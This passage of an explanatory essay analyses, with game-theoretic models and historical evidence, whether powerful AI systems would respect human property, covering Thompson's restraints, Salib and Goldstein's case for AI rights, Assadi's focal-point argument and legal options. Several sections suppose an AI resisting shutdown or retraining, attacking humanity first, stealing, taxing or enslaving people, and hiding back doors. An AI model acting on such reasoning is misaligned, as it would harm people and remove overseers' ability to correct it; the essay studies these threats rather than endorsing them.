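A threat to punish the AI protects people only if they would want to carry it out, so we can solve the game by starting with the last move. Once the AI has stolen the zinc, people lose 10 by doing nothing and 4 by punishing it, so they punish it. The AI can foresee this, so it trades, because it would get 6 from trade and −8 from theft. If people would instead lose 15 by punishing the AI, they would rather accept the loss of 10. The AI knows this, so it steals, because it would get 10 from theft and only 6 from trade.

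Thompson notes that people might sensibly tolerate some thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime. This could allow the slow dilution of property described earlier. If people lose 1 from each theft and 4 from each punishment, the AI can steal a hundred times without any single theft being worth punishing. To prevent this, people would have to commit to punishing early thefts at a loss.

In the second case, no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AI systems control neighbouring areas. People can respond to theft by moving their zinc production to a rival that takes less. Suppose the local AI can steal 50 tonnes this year, after which people leave and it gets only 5 tonnes a year. Or it can skim 25 tonnes every year, and people stay. Let *δ* be the value it places today on receiving a tonne next year. Skimming is worth 25/(1 − *δ*) and stealing is worth 50 + 5*δ*/(1 − *δ*),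 so it skims if *δ* is at least 25/45, or about 0.56. If *S* is the gain from stealing once, *T* the yearly gain from skimming, and *s* the yearly gain after people have left, the general condition is

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The AI never pays for zinc in this case, because skimming is cheaper. Moving also helps people only if a rival takes less. Thompson suggests a rival might need less zinc, be kinder or be better at stealing. If every rival were just as greedy, or they all agreed not to compete, people would have nowhere better to go.

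### Why a secure ruler doesn't take everything

In the third case, people can't leave, but the AI's encompassing interest protects them. An encompassing interest is a ruler's stake in the total output of the people it taxes. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who developed it further with Martin McGuire in a model of autocratic government. A ruler who expects to stay in power receives a share of what people produce, so he loses revenue if they produce less. He will stop raising taxes when a higher rate would reduce his total revenue.

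Suppose people produce 100 tonnes of zinc a year when untaxed, and one tonne less for each percentage point of tax. At a tax rate of *t*, expressed as a fraction, they produce 100(1 − *t*) tonnes and the ruler collects 100*t*(1 − *t*) of them.

| Tax rate | Zinc produced | Ruler collects | People keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |
| 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
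| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ruler does best with a 50% tax. People would much prefer 10%, but they still keep 25 tonnes that they would lose to a ruler who took everything. The ruler also has a reason to help them, since he gets half of any extra zinc. He would spend 4 tonnes on a clinic that raised output by 10 tonnes, but not on one that raised it by 6. He might even limit his own power, for example by committing to a fixed tax rate, if this encouraged people to dig more mines.

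The ruler could still seize this year's 50 tonnes instead of taxing it. If people then produced only 5 tonnes a year, he would face the same choice as the AI whose subjects could flee, and would prefer taxing if *δ* were at least 0.56. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough because it could make backups of itself and has no natural lifespan. Some researchers want to build AI that cares only about the near future, so that it has less reason to seek power or resist being shut down. Thompson therefore warns that this could backfire, because if such an AI gained power anyway, it would have less reason to leave people anything.

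This argument offers more protection for people's ability to produce than for their property. The AI sets the tax, and nobody can appeal. Thompson acknowledges that the same reasoning applies if the AI enslaves people, since a patient slave owner would feed and educate them if this raised their output. The enslaved people would be alive, and perhaps healthy, but would own nothing.

In the fourth case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, perhaps because many AI systems have uncertain claims to the same zinc. People first choose how much to produce. If they produce a lot, the AI steals it. If they produce only enough for themselves, the AI can steal that small amount, ignore them and look elsewhere, or pay in advance for zinc that they will produce later. If the trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring them is worth 8, it will pay in advance as long as it values a tonne later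 at least 80% as much as a tonne now. Thompson adapts this from Peter Leeson's model of bandits and producers in precolonial west central Africa.

He assumes that people would keep their promise, because otherwise the AI would take what little they had. But his model leaves out the effort they could save by breaking it, since they gain the same amount from the advance whether or not they then do the work. If that effort were large, they might prefer to take the advance and lose what they had. The AI would foresee this and refuse to pay in advance.

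Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the AI, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. In all but the first case, however, people's bargaining power comes from zinc they have yet to produce.

### What happens when people produce nothing

Full automation of labour could remove that bargaining power. Thompson expects comparative advantage to keep people's work useful to the AI, but Kulveit's objection about copying applies here too. People also use resources that machines could use more productively. If someone produces one tonne of zinc a year on land where machines could produce five, the AI gets four tonnes less each year.

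People may still own a great deal when they produce almost nothing. The table shows what each argument assumes and whether it would protect owners who produce nothing.

| Argument | Speed of change | Number of AI systems | Obedience to law | Protection for owners who produce nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Too fast to replace the rules, or slow enough to police them | Any number, if no company has a decisive lead | Essential | Yes, while AI obeys |
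| Hanson's shared law | Slow enough for a common law to develop | Many | AI systems hold one another to the law | Yes, if the law still covers people |
| Sanctions | Slow enough for people to keep the power to punish | One or more | Out of fear of punishment | Yes, while people can punish |
| Exit to rivals | Slow enough for rivals to earn reputations | Several that compete | None | Weak, and only for movable wealth |
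| Encompassing interest | Slow enough for people to stay productive | One, or several acting together | None | No |
| Trade on credit | Slow enough for people to deliver what they promise | One or more | None | No |

Encompassing interest fails most clearly. Suppose people own land and machines worth 200 tonnes of zinc to the AI, and also produce *Y* tonnes a year, of which it takes half in tax. If it seizes everything, it gets 200 + *Y* at once and people produce nothing afterwards. Taxing is then better only if *δ* is at least

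1 − *Y*/(2(200 + *Y*)).

| Zinc people produce each year | Lowest *δ* at which taxing is better |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.976 |
| 1 | 0.9975 |
| 0 | None below 1 |

The less people produce, the more patient the AI must be to leave them their property. With *δ* at 0.95, it would tax people who steadily produced more than about 22 tonnes and rob those who produced less. If output declined gradually, a patient AI could therefore tax people for years, then take their land when it no longer expected much tax. The AI's own long life would not protect them, because its restraint depends on how long they remain worth taxing.

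The result is worse for people whose income comes from machines that run without them. Suppose the machines produce 20 tonnes a year whoever owns them. The AI gets 10 tonnes a year by taxing the owners at 50%, and 20 by taking the machines. Because seizure yields more every year, even a very patient AI would gain more from it than from taxing. McGuire and Olson's ruler avoids taking everything because his subjects would work less, but a machine's output need not fall when its human owner loses it.

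Trade on credit fails for a similar reason. People in that case can refuse to produce zinc, which leaves the AI nothing to steal, but it could steal land and machines because they already exist. Thompson assumes that people who produce only for themselves are hardly worth robbing, which would no longer be true if they owned 200 tonnes' worth of property. They could threaten to wreck their machines, but that would punish the theft afterwards rather than withhold production, and they couldn't wreck land.

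Being able to leave might still help owners whose property can be moved. A rival AI could attract wealthy people by taking only a fifth of what they brought, hoping that others would follow. If ten owners might come, each with property worth 100, taking 20 from each would gain the rival 200, while taking everything from the first would gain it only 100, because nobody else would come. This protects owners only if the rival cannot tell when the last one will arrive. If it knew that the tenth was the last, it would have no reason to spare them. The tenth would foresee this and stay away, making the ninth the last, and the same reasoning continues back to the first. People who only own things may eventually run out of property to move, so they give the rival a less lasting reason for restraint than people who produce things each year.

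Thompson briefly considers an AI that is self-sufficient and does not want people's resources. It would have little reason to steal, though it might harm people by accident, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, provided that it was easy enough to agree on terms and enforce them. But an AI that wanted nothing people owned would have no use for the payment, and one that did want something they owned might take it. Payment could still work if taking the property would be worse for the AI than reducing the pollution.

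Sanctions are therefore the only one of Thompson's four restraints that could fully protect owners who produce nothing. Such owners could still cut off an AI's electricity or keep a deposit that it paid as a guarantee of good behaviour. Those who live entirely on their property would also have more to lose from theft, which could make them more willing to punish it. But if AI systems ran the power stations, banks and courts, people could punish one AI only if others followed their orders. The argument began with an AI indifferent to the law, but it would then depend, like Alexander's and Hanson's, on AI systems that obey the law.

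## The case for letting AI systems own property

An AI system that owned property would have something to lose if property rights collapsed. Some writers therefore propose letting AI systems earn wages, sign contracts and own things, so that they have their own reasons to uphold the law that protects human owners. The proposal applies to future systems that pursue lasting goals, whether or not they are conscious.

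### Why each side might attack first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Salib and philosopher Goldstein start from the fact that the law treats an AI system as its maker's property. They consider an AI that can plan, has some goals its makers don't share, and is strong enough to threaten people but not certain to defeat them. If it shares 40% of its owner's goals and a replacement would share 80%, the owner has good reason to replace it. The AI can foresee this and has reason to resist. Since police and governments would take the owner's side, it also has reason to disempower those institutions.

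Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between one AI and humanity. Each side can attack or hold back, and an attack is an attempt to end the other side's power permanently. An attack by humanity could include shutting the AI down or retraining it. The AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | People attack | People hold back |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI holds back | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

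The AI gets more by attacking, whether people attack (1,000 instead of nothing) or hold back (5,000 instead of 3,000). The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if both had held back. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and that order reflects the assumptions that a winner can use the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first is an advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a milder conflict.

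Threatening to punish this AI would not help. Thompson's AI bought zinc instead of stealing it because people could punish theft, but this AI already expects people to shut it down, so a fine would give it nothing more to lose.

A law against deleting AI systems might help, but only if the payoffs are right. Suppose people could get 5,000 by exploiting an AI, and the law shifts 1,500 of that to the AI. The AI would then get 1,500 by obeying and 1,000 by fighting back, so it would obey, and people would keep 3,500. But if exploiting it were worth only 3,999, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep it obedient, leaving them at most 2,999. They would do better by leaving the AI alone, and then it would attack. People would also have to keep giving something up for as long as the law lasted, so the AI might doubt that they would keep it.

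### How small trades change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be useless, because there might be no court left after an attack to enforce it. But an AI could sell people a new vaccine in return for computing time. If an honest trade is worth 3 to each side, a side that takes delivery and refuses to pay might gain 5 and leave the other with nothing. If a court would award damages that reduce the 5 to 2, both sides do better by trading honestly. The AI also needs property rights, since otherwise its owner could confiscate the computing time.

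An attack that gains 5,000 can happen only once, but trades that gain each side 3 can continue, and after 1,667 of them each side has gained 5,001.

| | People attack | People keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI keeps trading | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

If an AI has property rights and people keep trading with it, it does best by trading too. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so there are two equilibria, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest that granting the rights could help both sides settle on trade, because it would show that people expected to gain from trade.

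How much trust this takes depends on what the trade is worth. If each side would gain *V* in total from trading, and the AI thinks that people will attack with probability *q*, trading is better for the AI as long as

*q* < (*V* − 5,000) / (*V* − 4,000).

| Trades expected | Total gain for each side | Highest risk of attack at which trading is still better |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 0.1% |
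| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 80% |

For trading to be the better choice, an AI that expected only 1,667 trades would have to be 99.9% sure that people would not attack. If it expected 3,000 trades, it would do better by trading even if it thought an attack quite likely.

Both sides must also be patient. Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting and say that including it would generally just require more trades, but if the parties discount future gains too heavily, no number of trades is enough. If a party values a gain from the next trade at *δ* times the same gain today, endless trading is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the party must value a gain a year from now at about 80% or more of its value today, which seems reasonable. With one trade a year, that figure rises to more than 99.94%. Peace therefore needs trade that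 is frequent, or valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

Above all, people must have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI could buy people's land and minerals and then have no further use for those people unless their work was still valuable. Like Thompson, they rely on comparative advantage, but because an AI can copy itself, they consider which resources the copies need. Suppose an AI wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. If it is short of chips, it gains by hiring people to maintain its servers, because their work doesn't use up chips. If it is short of energy, it would rather take the energy that keeps people alive and let them "starve in the dark." Trade therefore protects people only while the AI's scarcest resource is one that people don't need to survive.

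The argument also requires that neither side knows when trade will end. If both knew when human work would become worthless, each would want to attack shortly before then, and the fear that the other would attack first would lead each to act even earlier.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis randomly given a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. The experiment is more relevant to a world without human labour, because it gave people a financial stake rather than work. But it changed how humans voted about other humans, and an AI might respond differently.

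### Secure property as a focal point

Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* drops the assumption that people have work to sell. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He argues that people could live entirely on their land and shares, and that AI systems would still respect their property because secure property is a focal point. Every owner relies on others to respect property rights, so violating one group's rights makes all other owners less sure of their own.

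Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and share out the property, which would come to about $3,000 for every American outside Alaska. They would also win if the Alaskans fought back. Assadi thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next, and would work and invest less.

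He points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned grain. In an interview on the AXRP podcast, he said that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. The example is a good warning against general confiscation, though Russia was also fighting a civil war. It is weaker evidence against seizing property only from one group that produces nothing.

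The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans work, invest and are much like other Americans, whereas retired humans might be neither productive nor similar to AI systems. AI systems could therefore agree to rob only those who do no useful work. Assadi replied that most AI systems would expect to join that group themselves. If weak, medium and strong AIs all work, the weak ones know that better models will eventually replace them and that they will then live on their savings, as people do. A rule that allowed robbing those who do no useful work would therefore threaten them too.

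The strongest AIs might never become obsolete, but they might still need weaker ones. If the strong AIs robbed people, the weaker ones could strike or demand higher wages. Filan suggested that the strong AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker AIs could wreck their data centres first. He also expected small models to remain the cheapest choice for simple jobs, so the strong AIs would have to build new ones to replace those they had destroyed.

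Filan's hardest question was whether people should spare pigs to avoid setting a bad example for AI, if the strong hold back from harming the weak because they fear being harmed next. Assadi replied that pigs cannot take part in a reciprocal agreement, and that most people have never considered that something stronger might follow them, whereas AI systems always would. Filan noted, though, that even most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarian. This is weak evidence about machines, but it shows that knowing the argument is often not enough to change behaviour.

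### Rules that might replace the present one

AI systems would keep the present property rule only if they would lose more than they gained by replacing it. Assadi considers three alternatives, which would limit ownership to a single superintelligence, to those with superhuman skill at coordinating, or to AIs.

A single superintelligence would have no reason to protect markets if it could do everything itself. Assadi thinks such a system could emerge if AI research sped itself up fast enough. In a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, the outcome depends on how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the number is above 1 and fizzles out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks past data make the two outcomes about equally likely. But past progress also relied on more chips and data, which would be hard to obtain during a sudden acceleration,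 so he puts the chance of such an acceleration at 5–10%. He accepts that his proposal would not help much if it happened.

AIs that coordinate well might agree to rob everyone else. Assadi answers that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they hide their strength or cannot bind themselves to keep promises. AIs could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one party might hide a back door in it. He adds that Amazon coordinates far better than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it doesn't rob him. This comparison is weaker than it seems, because a state protects the ice cream seller from Amazon, and such a state might not survive.

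The third rule would exclude only humans, as Lermen suggested AIs might do. Assadi replies that the world can be divided in many natural ways, few of which lead to wars of extermination. If people and AIs worked in the same firms and owned shares in the same companies, other divisions might matter more to them than the one between humans and AIs. Denying AIs any rights would strengthen that division by giving them a shared grievance. He compares this to slave revolts in which rebels killed free people indiscriminately.

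The reply is strongest while people still do some of the work. Once they do none, it becomes easier to draw a line between people and AIs, and the argument depends on AIs' fear of becoming obsolete. An AI that developers kept upgrading would never expect to become obsolete, so that fear would not restrain it. Assadi raised this case himself and asked why people could not be upgraded as well. Filan thought that would be harder, since nobody designed the brain to be upgraded. Assadi answered that it would not have to be as easy as upgrading AIs.

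Assadi therefore relies on gradual progress. When he wrote, at the turn of 2026, the best systems could solve olympiad mathematics problems but struggled to book a flight. He inferred that AI would take over jobs unevenly, so for a long period AIs would use and come to depend on human banks, courts and contracts. He also thought conquerors were most likely to take everything when they were far more advanced and arrived suddenly, as the British did in Tasmania. Uneven abilities make a sudden arrival less likely, but we can't infer from them whether the transition would last five years or fifty.

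Filan also raised the danger that some AI might rob people even though it was unwise, and that others might follow. If each of 100 kinds of AI independently had a 0.5% chance of doing so, there would be a 39% chance that at least one would. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and suggested that AIs might police one another. He guessed that the risk of human extinction or enslavement would be 5–10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

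### Paying for AI that can keep its wages

If AI systems owned their wages, companies would need another way to recover the cost of training them. Assadi expects companies to train AIs that willingly hand over much of what they earn. Only an AI that shared its maker's goals would do so, which would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment. The danger of a revolt gives each company a weaker reason, because the whole world would share the damage, whereas a badly aligned AI that kept its wages would cost its own maker money.

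Filan objected that a company able to train such generosity could also train obedience, and people would then be safe without AI property. Assadi largely agreed, as long as the company could keep doing so forever. But he expects values to drift from one generation of AIs to the next, and he wants property rights to protect people when alignment no longer does. If alignment turned out to be hard, companies might build fewer AIs, so the proposal would work as a partial pause. A compromise would give the company a share of each AI's earnings.

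| | Salib and Goldstein | Assadi |
|---|---|---|
| Why AI leaves people's property alone | Trade with people is worth more than conflict | Robbing people makes other owners less secure |
| Human labour | Must stay valuable | Can be worthless |
| Number of AIs | Works with one | Needs many, with different abilities |
| AI's goals | Taken as given | Companies have more reason to align them |

### If AI systems came to own nearly everything

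One objection is that AI systems with property would grow rich and use their wealth to overpower people. Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI strong enough to threaten people would attack immediately if it had no rights, so rights would at worst delay the conflict. They admit that the delay could make things worse if people could have won at first but not later.

They would therefore attach duties to the rights. An AI would not be allowed to improve its own abilities without human oversight, buy weapons or invest in political influence, and it might have to report how it used its computing power. An AI that broke these rules could lose property, a penalty that is possible only if AIs can own it. They would also deny AIs broad rights to privacy and to copy themselves freely. These rules would work only if regulators could detect violations and were willing to punish a very rich offender.

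Salib and Goldstein also explain why a stronger party might prefer a settlement. Suppose war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40% from war, so any division that gives both sides more than 40% is better than fighting. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 95%, it expects 76% from war and people expect 4%. A peaceful division is still possible, but the most that people can hope to keep falls from 60% to 24%.

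Assadi concedes on the AXRP podcast that AIs will control most property whatever the law is, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. The earlier calculation of ownership shares showed how quickly this could happen. He thinks people would have no reason to fight over AIs' larger share, since they could still be rich in absolute terms.

AIs could have less reason to seize human wealth if people own only a small share of the total. Suppose people own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and AIs would divide it in proportion to what each already has. Each AI's wealth would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *h*). If the seizure also raised an AI's chance of later losing everything by *p*, its expected wealth would be (1 − *p*)/(1 − *h*) times what it had before, which is a loss whenever *p* is greater than *h*. AIs would therefore expect to lose from the seizure if they thought the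 added risk exceeded 50 percentage points when people own half of all wealth, or just one point when people own 1%.

This supports Assadi, even if seizure caused no other damage. But if AIs were confident that robbery would stop with humans, *p* would be close to zero and even 1% of all wealth would be worth taking. That 1% might still include land and energy that AIs wanted badly.

### Taxes that people could not pay

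AIs might take people's wealth through a general tax, which would avoid setting a precedent for robbery. Suppose the plot under a person's home could earn 100,000 a year as a site for servers, and the law taxes land at 80% of what it could earn. She owes 80,000 a year even though she uses the plot only as a home. If her income is 50,000, she has to sell, and the plot is worth only a fifth of its former price because a buyer would keep a fifth of the rent after tax.

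Defenders reply that AI landowners would pay the land tax too, and might fear that another group would use a similar tax against them. People could also pay from other investments. Someone with shares worth 1 million that grew by 20% a year could cover the bill and still become richer. These answers are reasonable for people with diversified wealth, but they don't help someone who owns only a house. AIs that rented their land or held mostly software might also vote for the tax with little fear.

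Another answer is to let AIs own property but not vote. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies can enforce contracts in American courts but cannot vote. Few governments tax foreigners so heavily that the foreigners' rights become worthless, because a government that did so would lose the benefits of doing business with them. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should vote.

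This reasoning mainly gives AIs a reason to trust human legislatures. People would also need a reason to trust that AIs with political influence wouldn't tax them out of their homes. The fear of losing business wouldn't restrain those AIs, because people who produced nothing would bring them no business. Denying AIs the vote might protect people for a while, but rich AIs could still influence elections if the ban on political spending failed.

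### Which copy is the owner

Property needs an identifiable owner, but software can copy itself, merge or disappear. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a home assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection. The copies consult AIs from other companies, and along the way an AI breaks into a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. If they had earned a fee, it would be equally unclear whether it belonged to a single owner or each of the eighteen had a separate claim to it.

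The paper distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification connects each action to a responsible human, as banking rules connect payments to customers. "Thick" identification picks out an AI agent with lasting, coherent goals. This lets the law reward or punish the right agent, which matters because a fine does not deter an AI if a different AI pays it.

Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, for both tasks. Humans would own the company and AIs would run it. It could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Its human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, and no action would count as the company's without it. The manager could delegate parts of this authority to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to a fixed amount. Courts would not need to decide which copy of an AI signed a contract, because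 the company would be the party to it.

Arbel and colleagues expect the AIs that run A-corps to organise themselves into stable agents. These AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so a manager would share control only with AIs that shared its goals. A-corps that gave control to AIs with other goals would waste their resources and go bankrupt. This is plausible for firms that compete for a long time, but a firm about to fail might have little to lose from breaking the law.

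An A-corp would solve the accounting problem better than the incentive problem. If its human owner could withdraw the money at any time, the AI would have little property of its own to protect. If she could not withdraw it, she would be like Kulveit's philanthropist, who could no longer redirect his own foundation. One compromise might be to guarantee the AI part of the earnings.

Copying also affects whether AIs would fear being the next to lose their property. If an old model regards its successor as itself, it may not mind becoming obsolete, provided that the successor inherits its money. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals might act as one decision-maker. That fits their two-player game but weakens Assadi's argument, which depends on owners being wary of one another.

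### What the law allows

As of late 2026, no country appears to let an AI system own property in its own name. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic person" for the most advanced robots, so that they could be liable for damage, but the EU has not created that status. Usually, whoever owns the software can take whatever it earns.

At least three American states have explicitly ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals and the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also forbid AI systems from owning property. Laws that only deny AI personhood would probably not prevent an A-corp, because the company would be the legal person, but its digital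 certificate would still need new legislation to have the intended effect.

Company law already offers a partial workaround. A company can own a bank account and follow a program's advice on how to use it. Delaware, where many American companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human, but limited liability companies (LLCs) have more freedom over who manages them. Since 2021, Wyoming has allowed blockchain software to manage one type of LLC. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up an LLC, bind it to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. It is uncertain whether courts would accept this, and many states dissolve an LLC that remains without members.

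Software can also control money without owning it. If a program alone held the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, it could spend the money and keep others from doing so. In Barzel and Allen's terms, it would have an economic property right without a legal one. But if somebody copied the key and emptied the wallet, the program could not sue to get the money back.

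## What history shows about rulers who did not need their subjects' work

Much of the disagreement about AI and property is over a factual question, whether rulers protect property because they need its owners or would protect it anyway. If need matters, property should become less secure when a ruler finds another source of money or labour. There are several historical cases of this, though none is a controlled experiment.

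### England after 1688

Many economists think English property became secure when lenders gained power over a king who needed their money. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the Stuart kings treated their lenders before then. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to repay the loan and made the lenders renew it. They got their money back only in 1628, after several years without interest. The crown badly needed loans throughout this period, but that need alone did not protect its lenders.

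In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. The crown then needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its debts, and judges became independent of the crown. Parliament also set aside particular taxes to pay the interest on new loans. In 1694 a group of lenders became the Bank of England, which could not lend to the crown without Parliament's permission. North and Weingast argue that people came to trust the government to pay its debts because Parliament represented the owners of wealth, who would lose from a default.

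| Year | Government debt | Interest on loans at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | £1.0 million | 6–30%, for small short-term loans |
| 1695 | £8.4 million | 8–14% |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720 | £54.0 million | 5% |
| 1730 | £51.4 million | 3% |

The debt grew from 2–3% of national income to roughly the whole of it in 32 years, while the interest rate fell. Lenders usually charge more when they fear default. Holland could borrow at 4% in the 1680s. If English lenders would have accepted 4% from a borrower who was certain to repay, a rate of 14% implies they saw a 9% chance each year of losing everything, because 0.91 × 1.14 is about 1.04.

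Other historians doubt that 1688 changed so much. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, a reply to North and Weingast's paper of the same title, find that the extra interest Britain paid for the risk of default stayed high for decades and even rose. Ogilvie and Carus (2014), in *Institutions and Economic Growth in Historical Perspective*, conclude that secure property rights did not suddenly emerge in 1688. Koyama (2026), in *Political and Institutional Development in England*, traces the institutions that could restrain the monarch back to the Middle Ages. Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, still considers 1688 a turning point, but credits different reforms.

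The economic historian Gregory Clark argued in 1996 that the returns on land showed English property was already secure well before the Glorious Revolution of 1688. If a field earns £5 a year in rent and buyers want a 5% return, they will pay £100 for it. If they also think there is a 3% chance each year that somebody will take the field from them, they will want a return of about 8% and pay only £62.50. If the revolution had removed this fear, land prices should have risen relative to rents. Clark found no such change around 1688.

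*Institutions*, a draft book chapter, extends the argument back to the thirteenth century. Between 1200 and 1349, the price of English farmland hardly changed relative to the price of its produce. By contrast, land near Ghent in Flanders lost more than 80% of its value between the 1550s and the 1580s, when armies were fighting over the area. The stability of English land prices is good evidence that medieval English landowners did not live in constant fear of losing their land.

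For people whom rulers don't need, whose property was secure matters more than when it became secure. The English crown needed loans to pay for its wars, and its lenders had allies in Parliament. Most English people had no vote and nothing to lend. The 1689 settlement made lenders' claims more secure, but it also let the government take more from everyone else. Clark estimates that taxes, including payments to the church, rose from about 6% of national income before 1689 to 14% afterwards, and that the government spent almost all of the new revenue on war.

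Ordinary people could sometimes resist. Clark gives the example of 1381, when a war tax worth about 1% of a labourer's annual earnings provoked a revolt. Rebels took control of London and executed the Archbishop of Canterbury. Clark's evidence therefore does not show that property would be safe under a ruler who had nothing to fear from his subjects.

### When rulers found other lenders

Medieval kings usually had reason to repay their debts, because they wanted to borrow again. John Veitch, cited by North and Weingast, found that kings mostly did repay, but that several of the worst seizures came after a larger source of money appeared. Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun operating on a larger scale. Philip IV of France took the wealth of the Templars, a religious military order that also provided banking,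 in similar circumstances.

These cases support the argument that owners become less secure when a ruler can replace them. Jewish lenders were as productive and honest as before, but Edward needed them less because he could borrow from Italians. Religious hostility also gave him a reason to attack Jews and made others less likely to defend them, so we can't tell how much of the seizure the Italian loans explain.

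The English case also provides evidence on Assadi's claim that robbing one group alarms all other owners. The confiscation fell within the period when Clark found remarkably steady land prices. Landowners apparently did not fear that the king would take their property next, or did not fear it enough to sell their land for less. They may have been right, since they were Christians and had armed tenants. Average land prices can therefore stay steady while a ruler takes everything from a small group that other owners regard as different from themselves.

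### Oil and democracy

Oil provides a larger set of cases because it can make a government rich without much work from its people. Political scientists call a country that lives on such income a rentier state. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested whether oil makes governments less democratic, using data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and related the score to the country's oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion and how democratic the country already was.

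He found that a country as dependent on oil as Kuwait, Nigeria or Angola lost about 1.5 points because of its oil. New oil lowered scores more in poor countries. In his model, a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lose 0.93 points if its income had been $800 a person, but only 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

Exports of food and other farm products did not have this effect. Ross points out that farming employs more people for the same value of exports and provides less money directly to the state. This comparison is more useful here than the result for oil alone, because oil and farm exporters both sell natural products abroad, but only farm exporters need many workers to do so.

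He also describes several ways oil could weaken democracy. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, so people have less reason to demand a say in how it spends them. It can buy support with jobs and subsidies, and pay for more police and soldiers. A government that earned most of its money from AI could do the same.

The main objection is that oil countries may have been undemocratic for other reasons. Many are in the Middle East, and when Ross allowed for the region, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 40%. He also compared each country only with itself at other times, which removes the influence of anything permanent about it. He mentions in a footnote that oil then no longer had a statistically significant effect.

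Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data going back to 1800 and found no sign that oil or minerals prevented democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on natural resources, and concluded that 45 of them had benefited politically or not been affected.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They point out that a country that became more democratic after finding oil might have done so faster without it, so the 53 countries need a comparison group. No country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did as late as 1949, so most of the years since 1800 provide little evidence about oil's effect.

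In one study, researchers found that oil had no strong effect on democratization before the 1970s but a large one since about 1980, with countries without much oil becoming democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When the researchers counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the other countries became democratic at five times the producers' rate.

One explanation for why oil began to harm democracy in the 1970s is that governments started to receive more of the money. Until then, a few foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept worse contracts. If this explanation is right, oil did little harm to democracy until rulers could live on the income from it. That fits the worry about AI well, because the harm depends on the government's income rather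 than the country's wealth.

Still, Andersen and Ross proposed this explanation after an earlier result had failed to hold over the longer period. Democracy also spread quickly through Latin America and eastern Europe after 1980, for reasons that had little to do with oil. Lall, who filled in missing data with statistical estimates, supports Andersen and Ross. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, find no robust long-run effect on several measures of democracy and civil liberties. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, point out that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, and that Indonesia and Mexico became democratic despite producing a lot of oil.

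### What happens when the oil runs down

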